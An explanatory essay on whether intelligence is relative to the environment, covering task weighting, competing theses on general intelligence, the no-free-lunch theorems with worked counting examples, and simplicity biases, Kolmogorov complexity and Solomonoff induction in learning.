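# Whether intelligence is relative to the environment, and what this means for measuring and forecasting AI

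## What it means to ask whether intelligence is relative to an environment

To ask whether intelligence is relative to an environment is to ask what it means to call one agent more intelligent than another. An agent here is anything that acts and can succeed or fail, such as a person, an animal, a chess program or a language model. Some researchers hold that a single scale could in principle rank all agents. Others hold that every ranking depends on a set of tasks, and that a different set may produce a different ranking.

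Three pieces of theory dominate the debate in artificial intelligence. The no-free-lunch theorems show that all learners do equally well on average when every possible problem counts equally. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) proposes a score that averages an agent's results over every environment a computer could simulate. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills.

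### Agents, environments and tasks

An environment is whatever the agent interacts with. It receives the agent's actions and returns observations and, often, a score. *Universal Intelligence* illustrates this with a coin game. Each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before the coins settle, the player guesses whether zero, one or two will land heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is right and nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, the guesses are its actions, the settled coins are its observation and the winnings are its score. This description doesn't depend on what goes on inside the player, so it fits a child as well as a program. A task is an environment plus a rule for scoring what the agent does in it.

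Suppose a player has to guess how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and always guesses one. If the coins are fair, this is the best possible policy, and it wins half the time. If both coins always land heads, it never wins. A player who keeps count of the results and changes the guess accordingly would do well in either game after a few rounds. Much of the dispute about general intelligence concerns how widely this ability to learn from results applies.

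### Scope and task weighting

Children's arithmetic is an everyday example. *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) compares children in Delhi who sell goods in markets with children from nearby schools who do not. In one of its studies, 85% of the working children calculated the right amount due and the right change in real sales. Only 10% of the school children gave the right change in a pretend market, with a time limit and no pen and paper. The school children did better on abstract subtraction and division problems, which the researchers read aloud and let the children solve with pen and paper. Their success rate was 59%, compared with 45% for the working children.

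The pretend market was an odd setting for the school children, which may explain some of the gap but probably not most of it. The researchers also gave both groups a school-style word problem about a boy who buys two vegetables, and 36% of the working children solved it at the first attempt, compared with 1% of the school children. The groups had learned different methods. Working children often round, calculating 43 times 11 as 43 times 10 plus 43. The school children relied on written procedures, and Banerjee said in MIT News' *Study in India shows kids use different math skills* that they "learned an algorithm but didn't understand it".

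Which group is better at arithmetic depends on which sums count and how much each counts. The set of tasks that count is the scope, and how much each task counts toward the average is the task weighting. A school examination made up of abstract sums gives market sums a weight of zero, so the school children score higher. If both kinds of sum count equally, the working children average 65 and the school children 34.5. On these figures, the school children score higher only when abstract sums carry more than about 84% of the weight.

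Invented agents show the same thing with rounder numbers:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average, equal weights | Average, weights of 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90 | 20 | 55 | 72.5 |
| Agent B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Agent C | 95 | 65 | 80 | 87.5 |

With equal weights, B beats A by 60 to 55. If task 1 counts three times as much as task 2, A beats B by 72.5 to 60. A overtakes B once task 1 carries more than four sevenths of the total weight, although the agents themselves have not changed. Agent C scores higher than both A and B on each task, so it leads under every possible weighting.

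### Performance, ranking and meaning

"Intelligence is relative" can therefore mean several things. It may mean only that an agent's performance varies with the environment, which the coin game shows and nobody in the debate denies.

Saying that intelligence is relative to an environment may mean that the ranking of agents varies with the environment. This stronger claim holds for some pairs of agents and not for others. A and B change places when the task weights change, but C stays first. How often real systems resemble A and B, and how often one resembles C, is an empirical question. The answer also depends on which tasks are included, since C might fail at a third task.

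The claim may instead be about what the word "intelligence" means. *Universal Intelligence* asks whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts quickly to new situations, while the adult can do far more today. Two people could agree on every test result and every weight and still answer differently, because one means the ability to learn and the other means present ability. Chollet adds that cultures differ over which abilities make a person intelligent.

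In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) approaches such disputes with a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that an exact replacement for a vague everyday word can be more or less satisfactory, but not right or wrong. Zoologists, for example, narrowed the word "fish", which once covered whales, because the narrower concept was more useful to them. Carnap judged a replacement by its closeness to ordinary use, exactness, fruitfulness for science, and simplicity. Chen applies these criteria to six definitions of intelligence, including IQ scores, the pursuit of reward and efficiency in learning, and favours one based on the ability to predict and to benefit from predictions. Carnap's method allows for several meanings, but Chen wants a single one, so that "more intelligent" means the same thing whether we are comparing two people or two machines.

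### Three theses about general intelligence

Three positions run through the literature, and writers often treat an argument for or against one as if it settled the others.

The *universal-measure thesis* holds that one correct measure of intelligence exists for all environments. Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They take the widest range they think reasonable, which is every environment whose behaviour a computer program can describe. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones. *Universal Intelligence* explicitly aims for a single definition, with no setting for each user to adjust. Someone who holds this thesis can accept the example of the children in Delhi, because they agree that results vary by task and claim only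 that one way of averaging those results is right for everybody.

The *scope thesis*, which Chollet defends, is the view that intelligence is always relative to a scope, but that a scope can be broad enough to be called "general". On this view, general intelligence comes in degrees, and any statement of the degree has to name the range of tasks. Chollet compares it with physical fitness. "Fit" is a useful word because people who run well also tend to swim and climb well. Human bodies can cope with far more than the savanna they evolved in, but they would still fail on the surface of Venus. Chollet explicitly rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale and proposes measuring machines against human tasks, because he thinks no other scope can yet be meaningfully assessed.

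The *no-generality thesis* holds that no intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast in December 2025 that there is "no such thing as general intelligence" and that people only seem general to themselves (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, argues at length that human intelligence is not general "in any meaningful way". *Extended Intelligence* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It holds that intelligence belongs to agents in contexts and that tasks change with their contexts, so one can properly analyse intelligence only for particular tasks.

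Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. This distinction seems close to the scope thesis, and Hassabis grants that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he also maintains that the brain could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, which is a claim about potential and puts no limit on scope.

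The scope thesis and the no-generality thesis are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. Chollet agrees with Goldfeder and colleagues that humans are specialised and adapt remarkably well within their range. He calls this "general" in a limited sense, a phrase that Goldfeder and colleagues consider a contradiction in terms. They anticipate the objection that the dispute is merely verbal, and reply that words matter a great deal when they name the goal of a whole field. That is a fair reason to choose the words carefully, but it isn't evidence that broad competence doesn't exist. The goal they propose instead, a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, is itself very broad.

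The universal-measure thesis is more open to challenge, because it requires one weighting of environments to be correct. But refuting it would not prove the no-generality thesis. Even if no weighting is right for everyone, an agent may still do well across many broad ranges of environments.

### Inductive bias and the measurement of simplicity

All three positions draw on ideas about learning from data. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but *Universal Intelligence* gives a longer formula that produces the same four numbers and then 58. Both continuations fit those numbers equally well, so the numbers alone can't explain why people choose 10. The choice also depends on inductive bias, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some predictions over others that fit the same data. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points out that people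 and machines both need inductive bias, because any data will be consistent with many solutions.

A prior distribution is one way to write down an inductive bias. It lists the probabilities a learner gives to hypotheses before seeing data, such as 99% for "add two each time" and 1% spread over all other rules. *From Priors to Predictions* (2025) notes that probabilistic models of human thought express biases in this form, while neural networks often have them built into their architecture. The design of a convolutional network, for example, lets it recognise a pattern wherever it appears in an image. (Chollet uses "priors" more loosely, for any built-in knowledge, such as the assumption that objects do not suddenly vanish.) A bias helps when it fits the environment. If most sequences that began 2, 4, 6, 8 continued with 58, a person who predicted 10 would be the poor learner.

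Most people are biased towards the simpler rule here, and a theory that uses this bias needs a measure of simplicity. One such measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols. A string of a trillion zeros has very low complexity because a one-line program can print it ("write 0 a trillion times"). If the string instead records a trillion coin tosses as zeros and ones, it almost certainly has no pattern that would allow a short program, so the shortest program has to contain more or less the whole string.

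Most strings are of the second, patternless sort, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) state a bound in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*: at most one string in 512 of any given length has a program at least ten binary digits shorter than itself. They add that patternless data are rare in practice, which will be important for the theorems. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and compressing a file gives only an upper limit on it.

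The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which a single letter means "print this particular random string", and the string would then count as simple. The definition therefore fixes a reference machine, the universal computer on which program lengths are counted. Moving to another machine adds at most the length of a translating program, which is the same for every string. For strings of a trillion digits, a translator a few thousand digits long hardly matters.

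The choice of reference machine can greatly affect the weights. Legg and Hutter halve an environment's weight for every extra binary digit in its shortest description, so a difference of ten digits divides the weight by 1,024. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that a suitable choice of reference machine can make any single environment determine almost all of an agent's score. Choosing a machine is therefore a way of choosing weights, and that choice seemed arbitrary when it was between equal weights and 3 to 1 for agents A and B.

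### Why benchmarks and forecasts depend on the answer

A benchmark is a scope with a weighting, often a list of tasks and a plain average of the scores on them. A new model that scores higher is better at those tasks under that weighting. Whether it is also more intelligent depends on which of the three theses one accepts and, under the scope thesis, on how well the list represents the tasks one cares about.

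Forecasts have the same problem. Legg has said that a "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) could arrive as early as 2028. According to The Decoder, Legg means agents that can handle many human cognitive tasks, but others use "AGI" for something much wider. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions by scope (anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do) and by whether the system must perform the tasks straight away or only be able to learn them, which gives eight possible definitions. A system could meet one of them years before another, or never meet the other, so a forecast that gives a date for "AGI" without choosing a definition cannot be checked when the date comes.

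## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

The no-free-lunch theorems imply that algorithms can't be ranked if every possible task counts equally, which is one way to avoid choosing task weights. David Wolpert proved a theorem of this kind for learning from examples in 1996, and he and William Macready proved one for search in 1997. The theorems hold whether or not an even average over all problems is a reasonable standard.

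### The theorem for learning

A learner in Wolpert's setting receives a training set, a list of inputs with their correct labels, and then predicts the labels of other inputs. The inputs might be photographs and the labels "cat" and "no cat". The rule that gives every input its correct label is the target function. A learning algorithm is any fixed procedure that turns a training set into predictions, so even a program that ignores the data and always answers "cat" counts.

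Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compares algorithms by their off-training-set error, which is their error on inputs that were not in the training set. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes the result as an equation:

E(Φ | d, A) = E(Φ | d, B)

Here d is the training set, A and B are any two learning algorithms, and Φ is the error on inputs outside d. E is the average over all possible target functions, weighted equally, and the vertical bar means "given". So any two algorithms trained on the same set have the same expected error on new inputs. The equation also holds with m, the number of training examples, in place of d, so the expected errors are also equal when averaged over all training sets of a given size.

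### Proof by counting

A small example has three inputs, each labeled yes or no, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible target functions. The learner sees the labels of inputs 1 and 2 and has to predict the label of input 3. The table compares three learners on all eight targets. "Always yes" ignores the data, "Repeat" predicts that input 3 has the same label as input 2, and "Reverse" predicts the opposite label.

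| Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Always yes | Repeat | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | right | right | wrong |
| yes | yes | no | wrong | wrong | right |
| yes | no | yes | right | wrong | right |
| yes | no | no | wrong | right | wrong |
| no | yes | yes | right | right | wrong |
| no | yes | no | wrong | wrong | right |
| no | no | yes | right | wrong | right |
| no | no | no | wrong | right | wrong |

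Every possible learner is right on exactly four of the eight targets. Suppose the first two labels are both yes. Only the targets in the top two rows fit these labels, and they differ on input 3. The learner has the same data in both cases, so it gives the same answer, which is right for one target and wrong for the other. The same is true of the other three pairs of labels. A learner here is a choice of answer for each of the four pairs, so there are sixteen possible learners.

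When learners make more than one prediction, they all have the same distribution of mistakes across possible histories, as well as the same average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, imagine someone who guesses each morning whether the day's bowl of oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier bowls turned out. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible guessing rules. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories and three mistakes in one history. Predicting that each day will resemble the last therefore leads to the same distribution of mistakes as predicting the opposite.

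*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the count for any finite number of inputs and labels. Suppose there are n inputs and k possible labels, and the learner has seen the labels of m inputs. Each of the other n − m inputs could have any of the k labels, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ target functions fit the data. If one unseen input has a particular label, the remaining n − m − 1 could still have any label, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of the functions fit. This number is the same for every label, so any prediction for that input is right for exactly one in k of the functions that fit the data. In the table, n is 3, k is 2 and m is 2, so two functions fit, one for each label of the unseen input.

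Their example has 19 inputs and 19 possible labels, both numbered from 0 to 18. The learner sees that inputs 4, 8 and 11 have labels 4, 8 and 11. About 288 quintillion functions (19¹⁶) fit these three observations. They divide evenly among the 19 possible labels for input 0, with about 15 quintillion for each, including label 0, which most people would expect.

Ebtekar and colleagues use the same count to show that a learner cannot use experience with earlier problems to work out which functions to expect when every sequence of problems has equal weight. They treat each complete problem as a single label and the series of problems as the inputs. However many problems the learner has solved, every possible next problem is equally common among the sequences that fit the earlier ones. Learning how to learn therefore requires its own inductive bias.

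### Two conditions in the learning theorem

The first condition is that the score counts only unseen inputs. In the three-input case, a learner that memorises the two labels it has seen gets both right and gets the third right half the time. Its average over all three inputs is 83%, while "Always yes" averages 50%. So learners' averages can differ if the score includes the training examples, but the difference comes entirely from remembering them.

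The theorem also depends on how errors are scored. Wolpert's result covers scoring rules such as zero-one loss, under which each prediction is either right or wrong, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that it need not hold for others. Suppose the labels are 0 and 1, learners may answer with any number from 0 to 1, and the error is the squared distance from the truth. A learner that always answers 0 or 1 has an average error of 0.5 over all targets, because each answer is exactly right for half the targets and off by one for the other half. A learner that always answers 0.5 has an error of only 0.25, even though it has learned nothing. Wolpert's companion paper, *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), covers the ways algorithms differ even without assumptions about the target.

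Scientists often choose between algorithms by cross-validation, in which they hold back part of the training data and pick the algorithm that best predicts it. Anti-cross-validation picks the algorithm that predicts it worst. Both are fixed procedures for getting from a training set to predictions, so the theorem applies to both, and under these conditions they perform equally well when averaged over all targets. Wolpert concedes that it is hard to construct a target on which anti-cross-validation wins, or to imagine a scientist who would prefer it. The theorem implies only that preferring cross-validation depends on some assumption about which targets are likely.

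### The theorem for search

In a search problem the aim is to find a good point, such as the shortest delivery route or the deepest place in a lake. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, take a finite set of points and a function f that gives each point one of finitely many values. The search algorithm doesn't know f. It examines one point, learns its value, and uses everything it has found so far to choose the next point. In slightly simplified notation, their first theorem is:

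sum over all f of P(y | f, m, a) = sum over all f of P(y | f, m, b)

Here, a and b are any two search algorithms, m is the number of different points examined, and y is the list of values found, in order. P(y | f, m, a) is the probability that algorithm a produces y when it examines m points of f. For an algorithm that makes no random choices, P is 1 or 0, so each sum counts the functions that lead to y.

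The count from the learning theorem explains why the two sums are equal. Suppose there are n points and k possible values. The algorithm always starts at the same point. The first value on the list determines its second point, the first two values determine its third, and so on. The list therefore determines the algorithm's route and the value of f at each of the m points on it. The other n − m points can have any values, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions produce the list. A different algorithm takes a different route, but the same number of functions produce the list.

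Any measure of success that depends only on the values found must then have the same average for every algorithm. Averaged over all functions, a program that heads downhill is no better at finding the lowest point than one that heads uphill or moves at random. Wolpert and Macready also prove versions for algorithms that make random choices and for functions that change during the search. The theorem does not cover computing time, so one of two algorithms with the same average may be far slower than the other. It also does not apply to methods such as branch and bound, which use information about the value of partial solutions.

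### Why revisited points don't count

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in any of three boxes. A searcher who never reopens a box needs two openings on average to find it, whatever order they choose. A searcher who picks a box at random each time, ignoring which ones they have already opened, needs three on average. The theorem holds only if repeat openings don't count, because otherwise the two methods would perform differently.

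Wolpert and Macready count only the distinct points an algorithm has examined. Many real programs revisit points, but any of them could avoid the repeated work by keeping a record. The amount of repetition also depends on both the program and the problem, in a way that is hard to separate mathematically. Wolpert compares counting only distinct points to leaving out the training examples in the learning theorem. Both choices are meant to remove differences that come from memory alone. However, *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that the equality does not hold for algorithms that revisit points, so a program that keeps no record can be worse on average than one that does.

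### Closure under permutation

The original theorem averages over all functions, but all search algorithms that never revisit a point also have equal average performance on some smaller sets of functions. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that this holds, by every measure of performance, if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling the values of any function in the set among its inputs always gives a function in the set.

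The three boxes illustrate both halves of the result. If 1 stands for the box with the prize and 0 for an empty box, the possible arrangements are 100, 010 and 001. Shuffling the boxes always gives one of these three, so the set is closed under shuffling. A searcher who opens the boxes in the order 1, 2, 3 finds the prize after one, two or three openings, depending on the arrangement, and the average over the three arrangements is two. A searcher who uses the order 3, 1, 2 has the same average.

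If the prize is never in box 3, the set contains only 100 and 010. It is no longer closed, because swapping boxes 2 and 3 turns 010 into 001, which is not in the set. The order 1, 2, 3 now takes 1.5 openings on average, and the order 3, 1, 2 takes 2.5. Neither searcher has become cleverer, but the first happens to start with a box that can hold the prize.

In *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, Sroka (2026) ran a slightly larger version of this comparison by computer. It used four points, all sixteen yes/no functions on them and all 24 orders in which a searcher can visit them. On the complete set of functions, which is closed, the results fitted the theorem. Sroka then built new sets of test functions by adding and subtracting the original ones, and on these some orders did consistently better than others. Sroka presents this as a challenge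 to the theorem's universality, but the 2001 result predicts this for sets that are not closed.

Equal weights aren't necessary either. Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, prove that algorithms perform equally well on average exactly when any two functions that are shuffled versions of each other have the same probability. Arrangements with one prize could be a hundred times as likely as arrangements with two, and every order of search would still do equally well, as long as all arrangements with the same number of prizes were equally likely.

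### How rare closed sets are

In an earlier paper, *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, Igel and Toussaint counted the closed sets. With three inputs and two values there are eight functions, and each of these can be in a set or not, so there are 2⁸ − 1 = 255 sets that contain at least one function. To count the closed ones, sort the functions by how many 1s they contain:

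- no 1s: 000
- one 1: 100, 010, 001
- two 1s: 110, 101, 011
- three 1s: 111

Shuffling the inputs never changes the number of 1s, and it can turn any function in a group into any other in that group. A closed set must therefore contain all of a group or none of it. With four groups to include or leave out, there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 closed sets, or about 6% of the total.

The proportion falls very quickly as the number of inputs grows:

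| Inputs | Functions | Groups | Closed sets | All non-empty sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 15 | 255 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 31 | 65,535 |
| 8 | 256 | 9 | 511 | about 10⁷⁷ |

With eight inputs, about four sets in every 10⁷⁵ are closed. (The paper gives an even smaller figure for this case, below 10⁻¹⁷⁰, but that does not follow from its own formula.)

These proportions describe sets picked at random, but people don't pick their problems at random, so Igel and Toussaint ask whether the few closed sets might be the ones that matter. They argue that this is unlikely whenever some points are neighbours and others are not. For example, a set might contain only landscapes in which the highest point is never next to the lowest. Shuffling the points of any of these landscapes can put the two side by side, which produces a landscape outside the set, so the set is not closed. Limiting how many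 separate valleys a landscape may have can break closure in the same way.

If a set is not closed, it follows only that some algorithms perform differently on it by some measure. The difference may be tiny, and the result doesn't show which algorithm is better. Igel and Toussaint describe the possible gain as a "free appetizer" rather than a free lunch.

### What the theorems do not imply

The theorems allow one method to outperform another on a particular collection of problems. For example, if only the first and last rows of the learning table can occur (all yes or all no), "Repeat" is always right and "Reverse" is always wrong. Wolpert has never claimed otherwise. In the 1996 paper, he expressly denies that algorithms are equivalent in practice, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out, and in the 2020 paper he describes the even average as a tool for proving things about other averages.

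Those other averages weight each function by its probability, like the weighted scores of agents A and B. Wolpert and Macready say that an algorithm's average then depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it will be used on. They accept that real problems are not all equally likely, but add that this alone doesn't favour any particular algorithm. To justify a choice, one has to know something about how the problems are distributed and pick an algorithm that suits them.

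The theorems also don't imply that a broad method must be a poor one. In the example with 19 inputs, any learner that sees three labels predicts the label of input 0 correctly for one nineteenth of all possible functions, or about 10²³ of them. A scope of a billion very different targets could fit among those functions. A learner that was right about input 0 for every target in the scope would still satisfy the theorem, because its failures would all lie outside the scope. Whether one learner could handle all the tasks people care about depends on what those tasks have in common. The theorem doesn't cover this, so anyone who uses the theorems to argue against general intelligence has to get that information from somewhere else.

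For the same reason, a gain on some relevant problems need not mean a loss on other relevant problems. Wolpert and Macready write that an algorithm that does well on one class of problems "necessarily pays for that with degraded performance" on all the rest, but the rest includes every function that nobody will ever encounter. Suppose the relevant targets are the four in which inputs 2 and 3 have the same label. "Always yes" is right on two of them and "Repeat" is right on all four. Switching to "Repeat" gains two relevant targets and loses none, because the losses are on targets where the labels differ.

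There is a real trade-off when two relevant targets match on the training data but differ elsewhere. If the first two rows of the table are both relevant, no learner can be right on both. More training data may separate such targets, but until then a learner can only favour one.

Under the theorems, any two algorithms have the same average score across all problems, but one may still win more often than the other. Wolpert says each wins on "as many" problems as the other, but only if bigger wins count for more. Suppose one algorithm scores 3, 1 and 2 on three problems and another scores 1, 2 and 3. Both average 2, but the first wins once by two points and the second wins twice by one. Wolpert and Macready allow that one algorithm may sometimes beat another by a wide margin and never lose to it by as much, even though the two tie overall.

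### "No algorithm is best at everything"

In Wolpert's setting, the best modern model is no better on unseen inputs than a program that always predicts the rarest label. *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019), a blog post on how machine-learning researchers use the result, argues that this is different from, and much stronger than, the usual summary that no algorithm is best at everything. That summary allows some algorithms to be much better than others on average, as long as none is best at everything.

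The summary fits another theorem of the same name, from a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David. In their theorem, every learner has some task on which it fails and another learner succeeds. Specifically, if a learner sees no more than half of the possible inputs, there is a target on which its expected error over all inputs is at least a quarter, while another learner makes no errors. The figure is a quarter because the first learner is wrong about half the time on the unseen half. The other learner may be a program that already contains the right answers and ignores the data, so the theorem doesn't show that, for any two practical methods, each must beat the other on some task.

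Sterkenburg and Grünwald recommend the weaker claim, partly because it doesn't assume that all targets are equally likely. It requires only that a suitable target exists for each learner. They also describe results by Gordon Belot that show how much the two claims differ. In some problems of predicting an endless sequence, no computable method is best, but some are strictly better than others, because for every computable method there is another that succeeds wherever the first one does and in further cases as well.

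## Whether the theorems apply to the world we live in

The no-free-lunch theorems compare learners by their average performance over all possible problems, weighted equally. Critics object that real problems have patterns, while nearly all possible problems have none. Defenders reply that people expect patterns only because of past experience, and that the theorems also apply to learning from past experience.

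### What counting all problems equally assumes

Suppose someone draws balls from a bag, each ball is black or white, and every possible sequence of colours is equally likely. Even if the first thousand balls are all white, the next is as likely to be black as white, because half of the sequences that begin with a thousand white balls continue with a black one. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz (2020), in *Meta-Induction*, gives the general formula:

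P(the next event is F | k of the first n events were F) = ½

This holds for every k and n, so evidence never changes the prediction. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that counting all problems equally amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Given that assumption, it is unsurprising that all learners do equally well.

Most possible problems are like this because most strings have no pattern. The answers to 1,000 yes/no questions form a string of 1,000 binary digits. By the earlier bound on short programs, at most one such string in about 6 × 10²⁹ has a program of 900 digits or fewer. An average that weights all these strings equally therefore depends almost entirely on strings that no program can shorten by a tenth or more.

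Goldblum and colleagues use this fact to prove their own no-free-lunch theorem. If the labels in a data set are random, a program that assigns probabilities to them can almost certainly save at most about as many binary digits, compared with guessing, as the program itself contains. This is because the program would have to contain the labels in some form to beat guessing. On 100 million random yes/no labels, a program of one million binary digits could save at most about a hundredth of a binary digit per label.

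### The reply that real problems are structured

Real labels compress far better than this. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks as compressors. When a network gives high probabilities to the correct labels, a suitable code can store those labels in little space. The total must also include the size of the network, which is needed to decode the labels. The total was still well below the size of an uncompressed list of labels for most of the data tables they tried, and for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs.

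*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that our world is "massively structured" and that the best way to perform well is to exploit this structure. But structure alone doesn't show that one learner could handle many kinds of problem, since each kind might have its own patterns. Goldblum and colleagues therefore make the stronger claim that real problems share a tendency towards low Kolmogorov complexity, and that neural networks have a matching bias. They first published their tests of this claim in 2023, and the models they tested are now several generations old.

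One experiment used tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays. The researchers turned each row into an image in which every pixel stood for one column, and trained a small convolutional network, a design meant for photographs, to predict the labels. Neighbouring pixels in these images have no special connection, so the network's built-in assumptions about images did not fit. It still performed well on new rows. They explain this with a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

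error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest self-contained description of the trained network, and n is the number of training examples. If K is 10,000 and n is a million, then with 99% probability the error rate on new data is at most about six percentage points above the rate on the training data. Such bounds accounted for most of the networks' performance. They apply only if the new data come from the same source as the training data, and are useful only if some short description fits the training data.

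Another experiment tested GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, on number sequences. The researchers listed the short formulas that combine the number 2 and the position i by addition, multiplication and whole-number division. The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, produces 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest code for a formula that produces it. The probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially as its complexity rose, and the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences higher probabilities than much smaller versions did.

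GPT-3 might have acquired this bias from its training text, so the researchers also examined its predecessor, GPT-2, before any training. They repeatedly set its parameters at random and generated a sequence of ten 0s and 1s each time. They now measured complexity by the length of the repeating block, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. Simple sequences again appeared exponentially more often. In another test, with 100,000 sequences of 100 symbols from each source, both trained and untrained networks produced simpler sequences on average than random choice would. But repetition is a very limited form of simplicity, and a tendency to repeat symbols falls far short of an ability to find the rules behind real data.

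Later studies have found similar biases. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes work in which Mingard and colleagues (2025) chose random parameters for simple networks that compute yes/no functions. The probability of getting a function fell exponentially with its complexity, which they estimated with a file-compression method. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that wide networks with random parameters are disproportionately likely to compute functions that much narrower networks could compute. They add that nobody yet knows whether this bias extends to all short programs. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, does only a limited amount of computation in a single pass, so it cannot carry out many short programs that run for a long time. Writing out intermediate steps loosens this limit.

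### Why past experience does not settle the matter

We believe the world is structured because we have met many structured problems. If we conclude that the next problem will also be structured, we are reasoning from the past to the future, which is the kind of reasoning the appeal to structure was meant to justify. David Hume raised this difficulty for all inductive reasoning in the eighteenth century. We can suppose without contradiction that the sun will not rise tomorrow, so logic alone cannot show that induction works, and it would be circular to rely on its past success. Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare the theorems to the part of Hume's argument about logic, because every learner fails in some possible situation and so logic alone cannot guarantee its success.

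Even if the future does resemble the past, someone has to decide in which respects. In the example from the last section, inputs 4, 8 and 11 have the labels 4, 8 and 11. The obvious rule is that the label equals the input, x. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that another rule fits too:

x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19

The product is zero at all three observed inputs, so the two rules agree there, but for input 0 they predict 0 and 9. Preferring rules from a small family doesn't help either, because the obvious rule belongs to a family of 361 straight-line rules and the other belongs to an equally small family of cubic rules. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called this kind of difficulty the new riddle of induction. Lauc (2018) argues in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?* that the theorems formalise Goodman's riddle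 rather than Hume's argument.

As the last section explained, earlier problems can't show a learner which rules to expect next if every sequence of problems counts equally. For example, with three inputs and two labels, there are eight possible problems. Even if every answer in the first hundred problems was "yes", each of the eight comes next in exactly one eighth of the sequences that begin with those hundred.

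Evolution has the same limitation. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine creatures that are each born with a fixed rule assigning one of 19 labels to each of 19 inputs. Each day brings a new input, and only the creatures whose rule gives the right label survive. If all possible rules are equally common at the start, only one in 19 of the creatures that survive the first three days survives the fourth, which is no better than chance. Selection can do better only if some rules are more common than others from the start. They think this was true of real evolution, because molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machinery, which makes simple functions more common. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) makes the more general point that someone has to choose the procedure for choosing procedures.

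Real problems are not all equally likely, but as the last section noted, this alone favours no particular algorithm. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, supports this point with another theorem. For every set of distributions over problems that favours algorithm A over algorithm B, other distributions favour B, and if all distributions count equally, A and B have the same average performance. But as Schurz (2023) points out in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, counting all distributions equally amounts to counting all problems equally. If one distribution gives problem X a probability of 90% and problem Y 10%, and another does the reverse, their average gives each problem 50%. Sterkenburg and Grünwald made a similar objection to Wolpert's earlier work, and added that anyone who claims that all algorithms are equivalent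 has to justify the equal weights.

Wolpert answers that the theorems are a mathematical tool and assume nothing about the actual universe. If so, they don't show that any learner's assumptions are false, and they give no special reason to distrust broad learners. Hume's problem is as serious for a program that only forecasts the weather as for one that learns many subjects, although the broad program needs an assumption that covers more subjects.

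### Solomonoff's bias towards short programs

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a single inductive bias for all prediction problems. His method combines the predictions of every possible program, with more weight on shorter ones. The combined probability of some data x is:

ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + w₃ν₃(x) + …

Here νᵢ(x) is the probability that predictor i gives to the data x, and wᵢ is the predictor's starting weight. The weights add up to at most one, and each extra binary digit in a predictor's program halves its weight. The probability that a given symbol comes next is the value of ξ for the data with that symbol added, divided by the value of ξ for the data so far.

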